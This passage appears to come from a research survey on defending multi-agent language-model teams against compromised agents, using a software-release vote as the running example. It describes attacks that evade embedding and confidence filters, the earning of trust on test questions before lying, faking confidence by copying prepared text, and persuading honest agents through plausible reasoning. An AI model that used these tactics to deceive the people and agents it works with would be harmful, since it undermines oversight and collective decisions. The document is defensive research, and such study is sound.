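In the third row, false messages are 0.156 from honest ones on average, while honest messages that support different answers are 0.162 apart. A cut-off that removes a typical false message would therefore tend to remove honest dissenting messages too. In the release decision, it could remove the report of the one tester who found a fault that the others missed.

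These are averages, so some false messages may still stand out, and a detector can use an embedding's direction as well as its distance. Against the gradual attacker, there was also a narrow gap for a cut-off, between 0.152 and 0.176. But the theorem depends on the distance to the nearest honest message, which is usually shorter than the average distance.

The next table shows the percentage of MMLU questions that teams running Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. The GUARDIAN defense looks for replies it cannot easily reconstruct, and the last column shows results for a filter based on the sender's confidence.

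| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| Obvious | 21.4 | 42.4 | 34.2 | 62.4 |
| Gradual | 36.6 | 43.4 | 32.6 | 62.8 |
| Mostly honest-looking | 39.6 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 48.6 |
| Encouraging disagreement | 40.2 | 44.2 | 35.0 | 46.8 |

G-Safeguard doubled accuracy under the obvious attack but did worse than no defense when the messages looked mostly honest. GUARDIAN did worse than no defense under all three subtler attacks. The obvious attack did the most damage to an undefended team, so looking honest seems to make a message somewhat less persuasive.

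The embedding defenses sometimes performed better than this. With Qwen3-4B on school arithmetic problems, accuracy under the three subtler attacks averaged 80.6% without a defense, 89.3% with G-Safeguard and 87.1% with GUARDIAN. The confidence filter reached 90.5%, only slightly better than G-Safeguard. Its advantage was also small in the last row of the table, at 2.6 percentage points.

### Whether to trust the sender's confidence

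The filter estimates how certain a model was when it wrote each token. If the model gives its possible next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty is the entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), while a choice between tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06. The filter averages the highest entropies in a message. It then either withholds low-confidence messages or attaches a confidence score, with an instruction for readers to give uncertain messages less weight.

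The newer filter computes confidence from the probabilities of the sender's model, so an attacker who controls only the agent's instructions cannot choose the number directly. This confidence is harder to fake than the stated confidence in the simpler version of CP-WBFT, where an attacker can claim 1.0.

An attacker who runs the agent on its own computer can send any text with any probabilities. Even when the operator runs the model, an attacker might raise the measured confidence by giving the model a finished text to copy, since copying usually involves little uncertainty. The three subtler attacks target embeddings, not confidence, so the results do not show how the filter would perform against an attacker prepared for it. The filter could also block a tester's honest report if the tester's log was hard to interpret.

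Both signals also weaken during a discussion. Without filtering, a measure of how well each signal identified the subtler attackers fell over three rounds, from 0.60 to 0.50 for embeddings and from 0.83 to 0.55 for confidence. If the measure is the one used elsewhere in the paper, 0.5 is no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to honest agents repeating what the attackers wrote. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time in a fully connected team and 16% in the sparsest random network.

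### How often models give way

An agent that changes its answer after a discussion might have changed it anyway. To separate such changes from those caused by the discussion, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o. They used 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. Starting from its first answer each time, each agent answered again under three separate conditions, in which it reconsidered alone, saw only the others' answers, or saw their answers and reasoning.

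The agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Of the 3,277 answers they kept when reconsidering alone, they switched 960 (29.3%) to another agent's answer when they saw what the others had chosen. Of these switches, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

A separate experiment varied how a single peer presented a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model adopted it.

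| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer with a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer with generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer with plausible wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Plausible reasoning was the most persuasive type of message for all three models. The persuasion rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary debates, because Hao and colleagues selected cases in which GPT-4o seemed likely to be persuaded. The plausible messages were also longer, so their content may not explain the whole difference. Generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer but DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely, so a defense tested on one model may not work as well on another.

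An agent that adopts the majority's answer may not have been persuaded. *Silent Dissent* (2026) describes evidence that models that yielded to a majority still represented their original premise in their internal activations. A count of changed answers therefore combines agents that now believe a false claim with agents that are only going along with it. This difference does not affect a vote, which counts only what the agents write, but it suggests that asking an agent again without the others' messages might sometimes recover its original answer.

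### A model of stubborn agents

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, use the Friedkin–Johnsen model from sociology to describe how opinions change over many rounds. Let b be an agent's belief, here the probability that holding the release is right. In each round, its new belief is

λs + (1 − λ)[ρb + (1 − ρ)p].

Here s is the agent's initial belief, b is its current belief, and p is a weighted average of the others' current beliefs. λ measures how strongly the agent holds on to its initial belief, and ρ measures how much it resists changing its current one. For example, if s = 1, b = 0.9, p = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the new belief is 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.45 + 0.3) = 0.8.

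If the honest agents have no attachment to their initial beliefs (λ = 0), a single agent that never changes its mind will eventually persuade every agent connected to it, because they keep moving towards its fixed belief.

In the release example, the seven honest testers start with a belief of 1 and the two compromised ones stay at 0. Suppose each honest tester gives equal weight to the other eight, six of whom are honest, and ρ is 0.5. Each round changes an honest tester's belief from b to 0.5b + 0.5 × 0.75b = 0.875b. The belief is 0.77 after two rounds and falls below 0.5 in the sixth, when all seven honest testers would switch to approving the release.

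A stubbornness of λ = 0.2 changes the result, because the honest beliefs settle at 0.67 and the testers still recommend holding. With λ = 0.05, the beliefs settle at 0.30. The recommendation changes at λ = 1/9. The result also depends on who hears from whom. If each honest tester hears only from a compromised coordinator, the honest beliefs settle at 0.33 even with λ = 0.2.

Abedini and colleagues compared the model with ten-round discussions among four to eight agents, one of them malicious. The agents answered common-sense questions or chose software tools, and each reported a probability for every option. The experiments used six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B. The fitted equations explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in the reported probabilities.

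The equations also predicted the last three rounds fairly well from the earlier ones, but this was not a very demanding test because beliefs usually settle within ten rounds. The language models did not use the equations, so a fit to their stated probabilities supports the equations as a description of the average discussion but does not prove a limit on what a persuasive attacker could do.

The effect of position matched the theory. In teams of six, the attacker made 65% of honest agents switch from a right answer to a wrong one when it was at the centre of a star-shaped network. The rate was 33% in a fully connected team and 24% when the attacker was on the outside of the star. These figures cover questions that all the honest agents answered correctly without an attacker.

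One proposed defense gives each agent a trust score based on test questions with known answers, and instructs the other agents to follow the most trusted ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, this reduced attack success from 9% to 2%. But an attacker that answered the test questions correctly before starting to lie succeeded 95% of the time, because the defense had instructed the others to trust it. Updating the scores on a random fifth of later questions reduced this to 15%, still above the 9% that the simpler attacker achieved with no defense. With Qwen3-235B, the defense reduced the simpler attacker's success from 22% to 3%, while the attacker that first earned trust succeeded 61% of the time, or 8% with updated scores.

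### Evidence that models resist

Language models reject some of the false messages they read. GPT-OSS-120B's 9% without a defense is low, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually rejected wrong answers, even in cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed susceptible. In the study by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o moved towards the truth more often than away from it when a right answer was available. After adjusting for how many others supported the agent's first answer, seeing the others' answers corrected 33.1% of initially wrong agents and misled 24.4% of initially right ones.

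Zheng and colleagues make the stronger claim that language models are more sceptical of false messages than traditional agents are, based on the experiments that led to CP-WBFT. In a fully connected team with six malicious agents out of seven, the agents' accuracy rose from 62.9% before they communicated to 81.4% afterwards on arithmetic, and from 27.1% to 74.3% on questions about safe behaviour.

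The first of these numbers, 62.9%, shows that the attack was mild. If all six malicious agents had answered wrongly, at most one agent in seven (14.3%) could have been right, so most of the supposedly malicious agents must have answered the arithmetic problems correctly. As in CP-WBFT's own tests, they were weaker models that made mistakes. The results show that a good model can help weaker ones correct their errors, but they provide little evidence about a sender who is trying to deceive.

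The insider agent that Ju and colleagues trained to mislead debates is a better test of resistance to deliberate persuasion, and it cut the honest agents' accuracy by more than half. This resistance needs to be measured separately from resistance to ordinary mistakes, and either may change with the next model.

### How the number of false messages grows

A count-based guarantee allows compromised senders to write anything, so a plausible lie weakens it no more than nonsense does, provided that no honest sender reads the lie before reporting. A discussion before reporting breaks this condition because it exposes honest senders to the lie. In the release example, the two compromised testers need to persuade only three honest ones for approval to win by five reports to four.

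AME would not detect this. With c = 2 and k = 1, an option needs three votes to be certified, and approval has five. The certificate is also correct, because three testers that the adversary does not control now recommend approval.

If a share q of the honest testers change sides, the number of false reports becomes

c + q(n − c),

and an honest majority survives only if this is less than n/2. For n = 9 and c = 2, q has to stay below 36%, which allows two persuaded testers. With 29 testers and two compromised, q has to stay below 46%. A larger team therefore helps, but no team is large enough if half of its honest members change sides.

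If each of the seven honest testers had an independent 10% chance of being persuaded, the chance that at least three would be persuaded would be about 3%. At 20% it would be 15%, and at 30% it would be 35%. But testers that run the same model are unlikely to be independent. If all seven always reacted the same way, and each had a 10% chance of being persuaded, the chance that all seven would be persuaded would also be 10%.

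The first round favours the honest side, because each honest tester reads six reports that recommend holding and two that recommend approval. Once three honest testers have changed sides, the remaining four each read five approvals and three holds, and the pressure to conform favours the attacker. Hao and colleagues measured the effect of such a shift by showing GPT-4o four peer answers that they had constructed. The model's accuracy was 89.2% when three of the four answers were right, 61.2% when two were right and 14.0% when one was. A small early success for the attacker can therefore lead to a much larger one in the next round.

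### Answering before talking

One defense is to have the testers report before they discuss anything, and have the deciding agent take a majority vote of those first reports. The adversary then controls only its own two reports, and holding wins by 7 to 2 if the deciding agent reads each report separately and correctly.

On ordinary questions, keeping agents independent may sacrifice very little accuracy. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, a majority vote on the agents' first answers was right on 76.22% of all 4,900 questions. Accuracy rose to 77.35% after the agents exchanged answers and reasoning, but it rose to the same figure when each agent reconsidered alone. Compared with private reconsideration, debate corrected the vote on 107 questions and spoiled it on another 107, while using 57% more tokens. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) also cites earlier work that attributes most of the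 reported gains from debate to majority voting. Du and colleagues found a much larger gain from debate on arithmetic, so the accuracy lost by keeping agents independent depends on the task and the models.

Telling agents to be more independent during a discussion is less effective than having them answer before it starts. Hao and colleagues gave agents this instruction in the fifth of cases where they seemed most likely to follow their peers. It reduced harmful answer changes by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The program could predict which agents would change their answers, but not reliably whether the changes would be improvements.

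Answering independently does much more harm when the agents know different things. The GPT-4o copies all saw the same question, so they had no private facts to share. In the evacuation example from Li and colleagues, each agent knew one fact that the others needed, so a vote before the agents talked would probably send everyone to the wrong town.

The testers could instead exchange their logs and test results while keeping their recommendations private. This would let them combine facts without the pressure of seeing which side has the majority. But every tester would also read the adversary's logs, so one convincing forgery could mislead several of them at once.

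For the release decision, the team could also vote before and after the discussion and approve only if both votes favour approval. Persuasion alone could then never turn an initial vote to hold into an approval, but a tester who found a fault the others had missed could still stop the release by convincing them. The adversary could block a good release the same way, by persuading enough honest testers that a working rollback had failed.
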